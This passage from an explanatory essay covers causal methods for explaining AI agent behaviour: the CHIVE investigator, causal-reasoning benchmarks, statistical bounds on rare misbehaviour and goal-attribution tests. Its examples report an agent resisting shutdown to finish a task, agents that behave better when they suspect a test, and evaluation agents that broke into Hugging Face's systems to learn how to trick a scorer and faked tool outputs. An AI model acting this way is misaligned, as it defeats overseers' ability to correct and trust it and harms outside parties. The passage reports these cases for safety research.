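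The agent's own account is still a good source of hypotheses. When Gemini failed to accept the shutdown, it consistently referred in its reasoning to finishing the maths task or saving its progress. The DeepMind researchers tested this explanation by changing the priority of the instructions and by moving the shutdown to the end of the task. The resistance disappeared both times, as expected if the unfinished task was the cause.

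## Having a language model run the investigation

The method in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) depended on people to think up every hypothesis and probe. In the grass-sand maze, the researchers could spot the confounder by looking at the floor, but they did not expect that to work in general, and they did not see how to automate the search with the machine learning of the time. Language models can now propose a hypothesis, write an edited prompt, run it and read the responses, so researchers have begun to use them to run whole investigations.

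### The first automated investigators

Researchers at MIT built some of the first such investigators in 2023. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes how they used language models as "automated interpretability agents" and tested them on FIND (function interpretation and description), a benchmark of functions. The researchers wrote the functions themselves, so they could compare each agent's explanation with the right answer.

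Some of the functions imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. The agent can only feed in words and read how strongly the function responds. In one example, an agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", sees the strongest response to "car", and then tries planes and boats. It concludes that the function responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel. This is close to the correct answer, "ground transportation", but that also includes trains, so the agent could only have found the difference by testing a word like "train".

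The agents did better than earlier automated methods, but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They usually found the general pattern and missed the details, especially where a function was noisy or irregular. The researchers thought the agents had sampled too little in those places. Accuracy improved significantly when the researchers gave the agents relevant inputs to start from, but choosing such inputs requires already having an idea of where to look.

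### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the program that found the misread randomNum function. It looks for odd behaviour in a target model and then explains it, in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
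2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
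4. **Verify.** A judge model reads the record and scores how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. It also checks whether each edit changed what the investigator said it changed. Investigations for the evaluation data need an average of at least 8 over five such scores.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout, which prevents the investigator from redefining the behaviour to suit its results.

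A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge. A lighter version, with 10 responses per edit and a single judge score, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the target model. The open model Qwen3.5-397B also produced successful investigations, at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

The screening step still took a good deal of human work. Given only written criteria, the screener flagged behaviours that were uninteresting and too similar, so the researchers repeatedly revised its instructions and examples after reading what it had flagged. CHIVE automates the experiments, but its users still have to decide which behaviours are worth explaining.

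### The renamed parameters

Renaming both parameters of randomNum nearly eliminated Gemma's error, and the investigator's other edits show why it blamed the names.

| Edit | Responses with the error | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Rename to "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% | −70 |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% | −80 |
| Rename to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
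| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | −13 |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | −43 |

The two names work in combination. Alone, they produced the error at rates of 17% and 7%. If each had an independent chance of causing the error, as in the noisy-OR rule, the rate for both together would be at most 1 − 0.83 × 0.93, or about 23%. The actual rate was 87%. The investigator noticed this and reported that neither name alone produces the error at a high rate.

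The investigator was less careful with the last edit. One of its hypotheses was that Gemma knew about the problem but avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful. Asking for bugs halved the error rate, yet the investigator marked this hypothesis "refuted" because the error persisted in 43% of responses. The result suggests that reluctance isn't the main cause, but some reluctance could explain the drop. The request for bugs could also have reduced errors by making the model check its arithmetic.

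The answer to the yes-or-no question is also the same whether a response gives the right range or no range at all, since neither contains the error. The investigator's report treats all 29 error-free responses to the renamed version as correct, which the yes-or-no answers alone can't establish.

CHIVE can also catch a model giving the wrong reason in its written reasoning. In a test on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, one prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame was clearly not enough to make the model pick it consistently, though it may have helped. Testing that would require putting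 an obscure show first.

### Why the measurements serve as ground truth

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause, and the bug-finding edit shows how that can happen. They therefore evaluate other methods against the measured result of each edit rather than the explanations. The measured result stays valid even if the investigator misunderstood it, because anyone can run the same prompt again.

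Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones, each saying that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. Claims are labelled true or false by the same 50- and 15-point thresholds that separate effective from ineffective edits, and those in between are discarded. The gap between the thresholds keeps sampling noise from turning a true claim into a false one. In the randomNum investigation, "upper" and "lower" and the request for bugs both fall into this gap, although both probably had real effects.

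The false claims are harder to recognise than claims about random edits would be, because the investigator thought each one promising enough to test. Under the 50-point requirement, true claims about less frequent behaviours can only involve edits that make them more common. A behaviour that occurs in 40% of responses, for example, cannot fall by 50 points.

Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions:

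- **Vague causes.** A judge model drops claims whose explanation is little more than a statistical pattern, for example that a certain combination of story elements leads to a certain character name.
- **Unstable results.** An agent repeats each edit from a description of its purpose, without copying the exact wording. About 90% of the claims survive.
- **Confounded edits.** A judge that doesn't know the result flags edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% survive this too.

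For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and after balancing true claims against false ones. The remaining claims therefore make the model's behaviour look easier to explain than it is. The researchers also report that more capable models produce fewer behaviours with a concrete cause, so the models people most want to understand may be harder to investigate this way. They repeated their main analyses without any filters and reached the same conclusions.

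### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the agent's behaviour on altered inputs. Yanda Chen and others proposed it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If someone attributes Gemma's error to the parameter names, a reader should be able to predict that renaming the parameters will prevent it. An explanation that doesn't improve such predictions fails by this measure, even if it sounds convincing.

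Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to find out whether tools that look inside a model help to explain it. They gave a predictor agent a conversation and one claim about an edit, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing text. They tried three tools:

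- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the Gemma claims. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

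| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts.

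The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already in the conversation available to the predictor. It still needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder gave for only 3 of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. Gemma once filled in "xqc" as the channel name in a request for information from the streaming site Twitch, although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

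### Why auditing games gave a different answer

The same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and see whether an investigator can discover it. A tool passes if investigators who have it do better than those who don't.

Karvonen and colleagues think the training makes these quirks unusually easy to detect. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, its activations contain that word even when the conversation never mentions it, so an investigator can find it by looking for concepts unrelated to the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so no concept stands out and the investigator has to work out which part matters.

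That is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of test also measure different things. Auditing games are about finding what a model is hiding, while CHIVE's claims are about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. A tool could be good for the first task without being any use for the second.

The researchers note that CHIVE is only a stand-in for cases where nobody can check the answer, since anyone who can sample the model can answer the test's questions by running the edit. They let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. They also don't know the highest score a predictor could reach, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

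In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic uses activation-reading tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. Anthropic also often makes claims in these reports about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it believed otherwise, which is a causal claim. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

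### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from investigations it had run on itself. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same predictions.

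The researchers then tried planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. They asked each model whether its answer would change if the hint were removed. In each cell of the table, the first number is how often the model answered yes when the hint had mattered, and the second is how often when it had not.

| Target model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
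| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice hint | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice hint | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly everything. Afterwards it did better than Opus on the opinion hints, though it still gave many false alarms on the multiple-choice ones. The large model almost never gave a false alarm, but even after training, when a hint had influenced it, it usually reported that the hint had made no difference.

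Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers tested the explanations by giving them to other models, which then predicted the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident recommendations for specific edits were often wrong. Strong predictors did better with the conversation alone.

### Whether inventing hypotheses is still the hard part

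Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a frontier model can nearly always come up with roughly the right hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. They looked at four odd behaviours whose causes other researchers had identified with the help of an interpretability tool. In one, a model replied in Russian to a prompt in English, because its training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving its cause, and asked ten times for five hypotheses. For all four behaviours, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts.

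There were only four cases, and somebody had already thought of the cause in each. Still, the result suggests that the bottleneck has moved since 2021. If a model can list the right hypothesis among several wrong ones, its success depends on choosing experiments that separate them and drawing the right conclusion from the results. Other researchers have tested these skills on problems with known answers.

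### Language models and the blicket detector

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the blicket detector into a text game. The game describes a room with a machine and four or eight objects, and a language model can put objects on the machine or take them off. After a limited number of steps, the researchers ask the model which objects are blickets and what rule switches the machine on. Any one blicket is enough under a disjunctive ("or") rule, while a conjunctive ("and") rule requires more than one.

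Suppose an investigator tries four objects one at a time and the machine never switches on. Under an "or" rule, none of them can be a blicket, but under an "and" rule with two blickets, any of the six possible pairs could be the blickets. An investigator who considers only "or" rules will stop here and conclude that there are no blickets. Testing a password and a deadline separately, it would likewise miss that an agent copies files only when it has both.

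In tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and several other models reliably worked out "or" rules but had trouble with "and" rules, even when the evidence for an "and" rule was as strong or stronger. Larger models and different prompting methods, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not remove the bias, and performance fell further as the problems became more complex.

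GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' conclusions resembled those of adults more than those of children, and suggest that the models may have picked up the bias from text written by adults. This comparison may be unfair to adults, however. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) points out that adults had failed on "and" rules in experiments where they only saw demonstrations. Adults who could choose their own tests did well on such rules, using few but informative tests. The models in the text game also chose their own tests but still struggled.

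Language models don't share every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 language models with people on problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred and one cause is known to be present, the other cause becomes less likely, but people tend to lower their estimate of it too little. Most of the models didn't show that weakness and followed rules more strictly than people did.

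Positive testing is another human habit that a model might have learned. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a way to measure it. A model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a set of objects for 45 turns, and the measure is the ratio of tests incompatible with its current guess to tests compatible with it. Someone running an automated investigation could calculate a similar ratio from the log.

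GX-Chen and colleagues found a remedy for the bias towards "or" rules. Their program prompts the model for hypotheses, removes duplicates, and gives the rest equal weight. It then instructs the model to choose actions that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, updates the list after each result, and repeats. The equal weights prevent this bias from determining which tests the model runs.

When the models started with enough different hypotheses, they explored better and, in the eight-object game, did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. The starting hypotheses still have to include the true one. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews work with the blicket detector and reports that none of the systems tested could revise its set of hypotheses when that set proved inadequate.

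### Reverse-engineering black boxes

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box. One was a short program that turned a list of numbers into a single number. Another was a rule for which strings of symbols are allowed, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The last was an equation for how much someone values a collection of goods:

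U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the quantity of each kind of good, and the model had to work out the weights aᵢ and the exponent r. It could see only which of two collections had the higher value.

In one condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples. Its scores stopped improving after about 10, while a program that applied Bayesian inference to the same examples continued to improve. GPT-4o scored higher at first on the programs and the strings, probably because it already knew what such rules tend to look like. The plateau suggests that an analyst who pastes a long log into a prompt can't count on the model to use all of it.

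When GPT-4o could also choose its own queries, it improved on all three kinds of problem. The researchers then gave the queries and answers it had collected to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that had chosen them. They conclude that choosing queries helps the model, apart from any improvement in the data. But the second copy also lacked the analysis that the first had written between queries, so the benefit may have come from writing that analysis.

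Geng and colleagues also examined 20 of the worst failures for each kind of black box, all from runs without queries. With programs, 17 of the 20 failures were overcomplication, in which the model invented a rule more elaborate than the data justified. With equations, 16 were overlooking, in which the model ignored some of the data or reached only a vague conclusion. With strings, 8 were overcomplication and 11 were overlooking. An instruction to "keep it simple" would therefore help with some problems and probably hurt with others.

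All these black boxes gave the same answer every time they received the same input. A trained agent usually doesn't, so an investigator also has to judge whether a difference between responses is larger than chance would produce, which these problems don't test.

### Right predictions from the wrong mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, and Qwen3.5 with and without reasoning. Each problem concerns imaginary crystals with properties such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. A computer generates a new structural causal model for every problem, so a language model can't recall the answer from its training. The language model receives some earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of a second crystal from its other properties. It also has to write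 down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

The experiments differ slightly from do(X = x). If the model sets a property to v, the new value is

X := v + Σ wₚ · p

where the sum runs over the property's causes p. The causes continue to influence the property, as they would if someone turned up a heater in a room that sunlight also warms.

The researchers scored each graph by F1, which combines the share of the proposed arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows that the model found. A perfect graph scores 1. With six variables, GPT-5.2 gave the following results:

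| Evidence available | Correct predictions | F1 for the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

With observations alone, the model predicted the frequency very well but got much of the graph wrong. This gap is partly due to the task's design, because the model can see all the other properties of the second crystal and needs only the equation for the frequency, while the graph score covers every arrow. The gap still matters when studying an agent, since accurate predictions of ordinary behaviour can rest on the wrong causes, as they could in the grass-sand maze.

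Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own. With four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Geng and colleagues likewise found that a model makes poorer use of experiments it did not choose, so it is probably unwise to have one model run the probes and another interpret them.

Many of the failures came from stopping too early. A model could run 12 experiments on a problem with four variables and 16 on one with five, but it typically used only about half of them. In the runs that failed, the final hypothesis often contradicted data the model had already collected. When GPT-5-mini had to check its hypothesis against all its data before answering, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 60%. With at most 50 problems in each condition, a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance, but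 the check takes almost no extra work and is sensible whether or not the improvement is real.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Most of the evidence for the bias towards "or" rules and for the plateau after 10 examples comes from GPT-4o and models of about the same age. CausaLab's strongest model, GPT-5.2, is newer but still older than the GPT-5.5 that Karvonen and colleagues used as a predictor. GPT-5.2 clearly outperformed GPT-5-mini, but answered only 64% of the seven-variable problems correctly. *CausalGame*, a later test by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), includes selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders. These are common in real investigations, but earlier benchmarks for AI scientists did not explicitly include them.

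In the randomNum investigation, Opus 4.6 correctly identified a cause that needed two names at once, which is a small piece of evidence about a newer model. It had an easier starting point than the models in the blicket game, because the error was already there and removing either name was enough to show that both mattered. The models in the blicket game started with an empty machine, so they had to think of trying two objects together.

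One successful case doesn't show how often Opus is wrong. CHIVE's judge scores how well the experiments support an explanation, but the judge is also a language model, and nobody knows the true causes of behaviours found in real conversations. Researchers could measure the error rate by training models to respond to known combinations of cues and counting how many of CHIVE's explanations name the right combination. These planted behaviours might be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the auditing games, so the measured error rate would probably be too low.

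## What an explanation supports beyond the probes that were run

An explanation of an agent's behaviour is useful mainly for untested cases. An analyst may want to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, work out what it would have done in an unrepeatable past event, or infer the goals and beliefs that guide it. These conclusions go beyond what the probes tested, so they can be wrong even when the explanation has passed every test.

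### New situations: the pick-up room

In the pick-up experiment from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, an agent has to collect a reward in a square room. Delétang and colleagues trained agent A with the reward anywhere in the room and agent B with the reward only in the southern quadrant. In ordinary tests, with the reward in the south, A collected it in 98.8% of runs and B in 96.5%. The researchers then moved the reward to places all over the room and ran each agent 1,000 times.

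| Quadrant with the reward | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| South | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| West | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| East | 98.7% | 50.7% |
| North | 98.5% | 23.0% |

In a room where the reward is equally likely to be in any of the four quadrants, B would collect it in only about 61% of runs. An analyst who saw only the ordinary tests might have concluded instead that B goes to the reward wherever it is.

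Delétang and colleagues observe that B does worse the further the reward is from the south, and suggest that B generalised to some degree. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because B's success rates in the east and west quadrants differ by 20 percentage points even though both are equally far from the south. With roughly 250 runs in each quadrant, that difference is far larger than chance would produce. B's starting position, which varied at random, might also matter. If B collects northern rewards only when it starts right beside them, its 23% success rate there is due to luck and not generalisation. Sorting the runs by starting position would show whether this is the case.

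### Dividing the input space

Nobody can test an agent in every possible situation, so Delétang and colleagues recommend dividing the situations into groups and estimating the success rate in each. The analyst should divide them by the features that the explanation treats as causes, and by any feature that training kept constant, such as the position of B's reward. Each group needs its own probes, because a sample of situations from ordinary use would include few or none from the rare groups.

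The analyst can then predict the behaviour rate for any planned use by weighting the parts:

overall rate = Σ (share of situations in the part) × (rate in the part)

If 70% of rewards will be in the south and 10% in each of the other quadrants, B should succeed in about 83% of runs. This prediction needs no new probes, but it assumes the rate within each part stays the same.

That assumption fails if a part contains different kinds of situation. B's 50.7% in the east could mean that it succeeds about half the time everywhere in that quadrant, or that it always succeeds in one half of the quadrant and never in the other. In the second case, moving all the eastern rewards into the half where it fails would reduce the rate to zero. A rate far from 0 and 100% is therefore a good reason to divide a part further.

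The number of parts grows quickly with the number of features. With ten on-off features, running 300 probes in every part would take over 300,000 runs. A causal explanation can reduce this number, because the analyst doesn't have to divide the situations by a feature that has no effect. If changing the wall colour made no difference to the agent's behaviour in a varied set of rooms, the analyst can ignore wall colour and use the probes to test other features. Some spot checks are still sensible, in case wall colour matters only in combination with something else. Similarly, correctly predicting the effects of edits to a prompt supports an explanation only for edits similar to those tried.

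### When a behaviour never appears

Safety tests often end without a single instance of the behaviour that the analyst was looking for. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent probes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of going unnoticed satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 probes without sabotage, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate of sabotage is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 acts of sabotage in a million runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean probes.

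The bound is higher if it must hold for several parts of the input space at once. With four parts, the analyst can allow each an error probability of 0.05/4 instead of 0.05, which raises the bound for each part from 3/n to about 4.4/n, where n is the number of probes in that part. If 1,000 clean probes are spread evenly over the four parts, each part has 250 probes and a bound of about 1.8%.

The probes must also be independent. Suppose an analyst runs each of ten scenarios 100 times and sees no sabotage. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent commits sabotage, these 1,000 runs test only ten independent cases. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such scenarios that lead to sabotage, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent probes.

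Even with independent probes, the bound covers only situations drawn from the same source as the probes. An agent like B could pass 1,000 tests with southern rewards, which would put its failure rate in that setting below 0.3%, and still fail most runs with northern rewards.

An analyst who knows roughly how deployment will differ can adjust the bound. If no situation is more than k times as common in deployment as among the probes, the rate in deployment is at most k × 3/n. With 1,000 clean probes and k = 10, that is 3%. But a situation that the probes could never have included makes k infinite, so there is no bound. Users who search for inputs that make an agent misbehave also make k very large, because they concentrate on situations that are rare in an ordinary sample.

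### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. For example, an agent might misbehave in 2% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of the analyst's probes but only 5% of real uses, it will misbehave in 0.1% of probes and 1.9% of real uses. The analyst then has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 probes, and would in that case report an upper bound of 0.3%, about a sixth of the rate in real use.

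More probes of the same kind would eventually catch this agent, because it sometimes mistakes a probe for a real situation, but they would not catch an agent that never makes that mistake. An agent that misbehaves only after an event that no test can imitate is a practical example of Moore's theorem, because it behaves exactly like a harmless agent in the tests.

The analyst can treat the agent's suspicion that it is being tested as another possible cause and try to change it. One version of a scenario might include obvious signs of a test, such as a user called "test_user_1" or a company with an absurd name, while another has realistic details and the same opportunity to misbehave. If the agent misbehaves at different rates in the two versions, results from the obvious one are weak evidence about real use. If the rates are the same, those particular signs probably have no large effect, although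 the agent may have noticed others present in both versions.

Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Comparing those runs with the others gives only observational evidence about how suspicion affects behaviour. Whatever made the agent suspicious may also have changed its behaviour directly, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

An analyst can make a probe more realistic by taking a transcript from deployment, changing one message near the end, and letting the agent continue. Almost everything the agent sees is then from real use. After release, the analyst can compare predicted behaviour rates with the rates in deployment logs. Agreement on common behaviours is good evidence that the probes were realistic enough for those behaviours, but much weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour, which an agent has more reason to hide.

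### Events that nobody can re-run

Delétang and colleagues point out that an analyst can't always answer a counterfactual question by restoring a snapshot. There may be no realistic simulation, as for an agent acting in the physical world, or the analyst may have only limited access, as with a company's proprietary system.

Their gated-room experiment shows what the analyst can do instead. Two identical rooms each contain a red and a green reward, and the gate to one room opens at random. An unknown agent enters the open room and takes the red reward. Would it also have taken the red reward if the other gate had opened?

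The researchers trained two reference agents, one to collect red rewards and one to collect green, and ran both many times. They then assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. Seeing it take red raised the probability that it was a red-seeker from 0.5 to 0.996. Their answer to the counterfactual question was 0.992, which we can reproduce by adding the two ways in which the agent could have taken red again:

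0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992

The first product is the probability that the agent is a red-seeker and takes red in the other room. The second is the probability that it is a green-seeker and takes red by mistake. Every number in the sum comes from the reference agents. As in the floor-memory maze, 0.996 probably comes from about 250 runs without an exception, so more runs of equally reliable reference agents would have moved the answer closer to 1 without adding any evidence about the unknown agent.

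The answer depends on the reference population. Suppose there is a third type that takes red in the left room and green in the right, and all three types are equally likely to begin with. If the unknown agent took red in the left room, it is now about equally likely to be a red-seeker or an agent of the third type, and the probability that it would have taken red in the right room falls from 0.992 to about 0.5. If only 1% of agents are of the third type, the probability falls only to about 0.97. We can't tell from a single run which population is the right one.

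Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that such counterfactuals cannot be verified empirically and are meaningless without a suitable reference population. The best population is usually other copies of the same model, run in situations as close as possible to the original event.

### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

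This conclusion is based on records of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the investigators took the agents' reasons for joining from their written reasoning, where the most common reason was learning about the scorer.

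The records are strong evidence of what the agents did, in what order, and what they wrote beforehand. The inferred motive also fits the agents' other activities, since many of them had already spent days looking for ways to trick the scorer. One coordinating agent appeared to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the evaluation. We would expect this if the inferred motive were right, but the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

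Records alone are much weaker evidence that the agents would have stayed out of the attack without that motive. The agents were receiving requests and assignments from one another, and a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might have joined because others asked it to, and then written a reason that made the request seem useful. Whether that training contributed was outside the scope of the inquiry.

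Researchers with access to the model could restart agents in an isolated copy of the environment, from just before they joined, and compare the two explanations.

| Change before the agent decides | If it joins to learn about the scorer | If it joins because others ask |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that Hugging Face holds nothing about the scorer | joins less often | joins as often |
| Other agents share the same information but make no requests | joins as often | joins less often |

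If both changes reduced the rate of joining, both causes would matter. Such re-runs would measure what copies of the model tend to do in similar circumstances. They could not reproduce the original event exactly, because it involved hundreds of agents acting on each other and on outside servers that have since changed.

The records also have some gaps and errors. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had faked, though all the cases they found were small tests. There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the analyst model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its analyses contained mistakes and often reflected the point of view of the agent under review, which may have made the agents'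 reasons look better than they were.

The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to cover both questions and acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months. Answering the first question properly requires intervening on the agents' circumstances, so the developer has to keep the model available.

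### Testing whether a system pursues a goal

Attributing a motive to a system means claiming that it has a goal, but a system can reliably produce a result without pursuing it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain DeepMind's causal definition, which counts a system as an agent only if it adapts when its actions start to have different effects.

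In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

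If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting cheese is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese will choose right, but so will a mouse with a habit of going right. The experimenter can tell them apart by changing p and q and giving the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

| p | q | Mouse that seeks cheese | Mouse that heads for the likelier square and ignores the ice | Mouse that always goes right |
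|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right | right | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right | left | right |

Changing only the cheese reveals the habit, but an experimenter also has to change the ice to find out whether the mouse accounts for the effects of its own actions. When p is 0.25, the mouse usually slips in the direction opposite to the one it chose, so a cheese-seeking mouse should choose the direction away from the cheese.

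Kenton and colleagues represent these changes in a causal graph that has extra variables for p, q and the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from q to the decision rule means that the mouse adapts its rule when the cheese moves. They give an algorithm that builds such a graph from experiments, and another that uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve.

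The mouse must be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has finished learning, even a cheese-seeking mouse will go to the usual place. For the same reason, most agents trained by reinforcement learning don't count as agents under this definition once training has ended. Their policies are frozen, so they would adapt only if they were retrained in the changed environment. Kenton and colleagues say that the agent is then the policy together with the process that trained it. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

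An analyst who can't retrain the policy therefore can't run the full test. A language-model agent is easier to test because the analyst can describe the change in the prompt, for example by saying that the "delete" command now archives files. An agent whose goal is to remove the files should then look for another command. If it keeps using "delete", it may be following a habit or may not have believed the prompt.

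### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Knowing an agent's goal is still not enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on what it believes its actions will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. Their main results assume that:

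- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, here a structural causal model of its environment.
- It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- Its model is right about the effects of every decision in the original environment. They call this grounding.
- The observer can measure the utility that the agent maximises, and has data on every decision.

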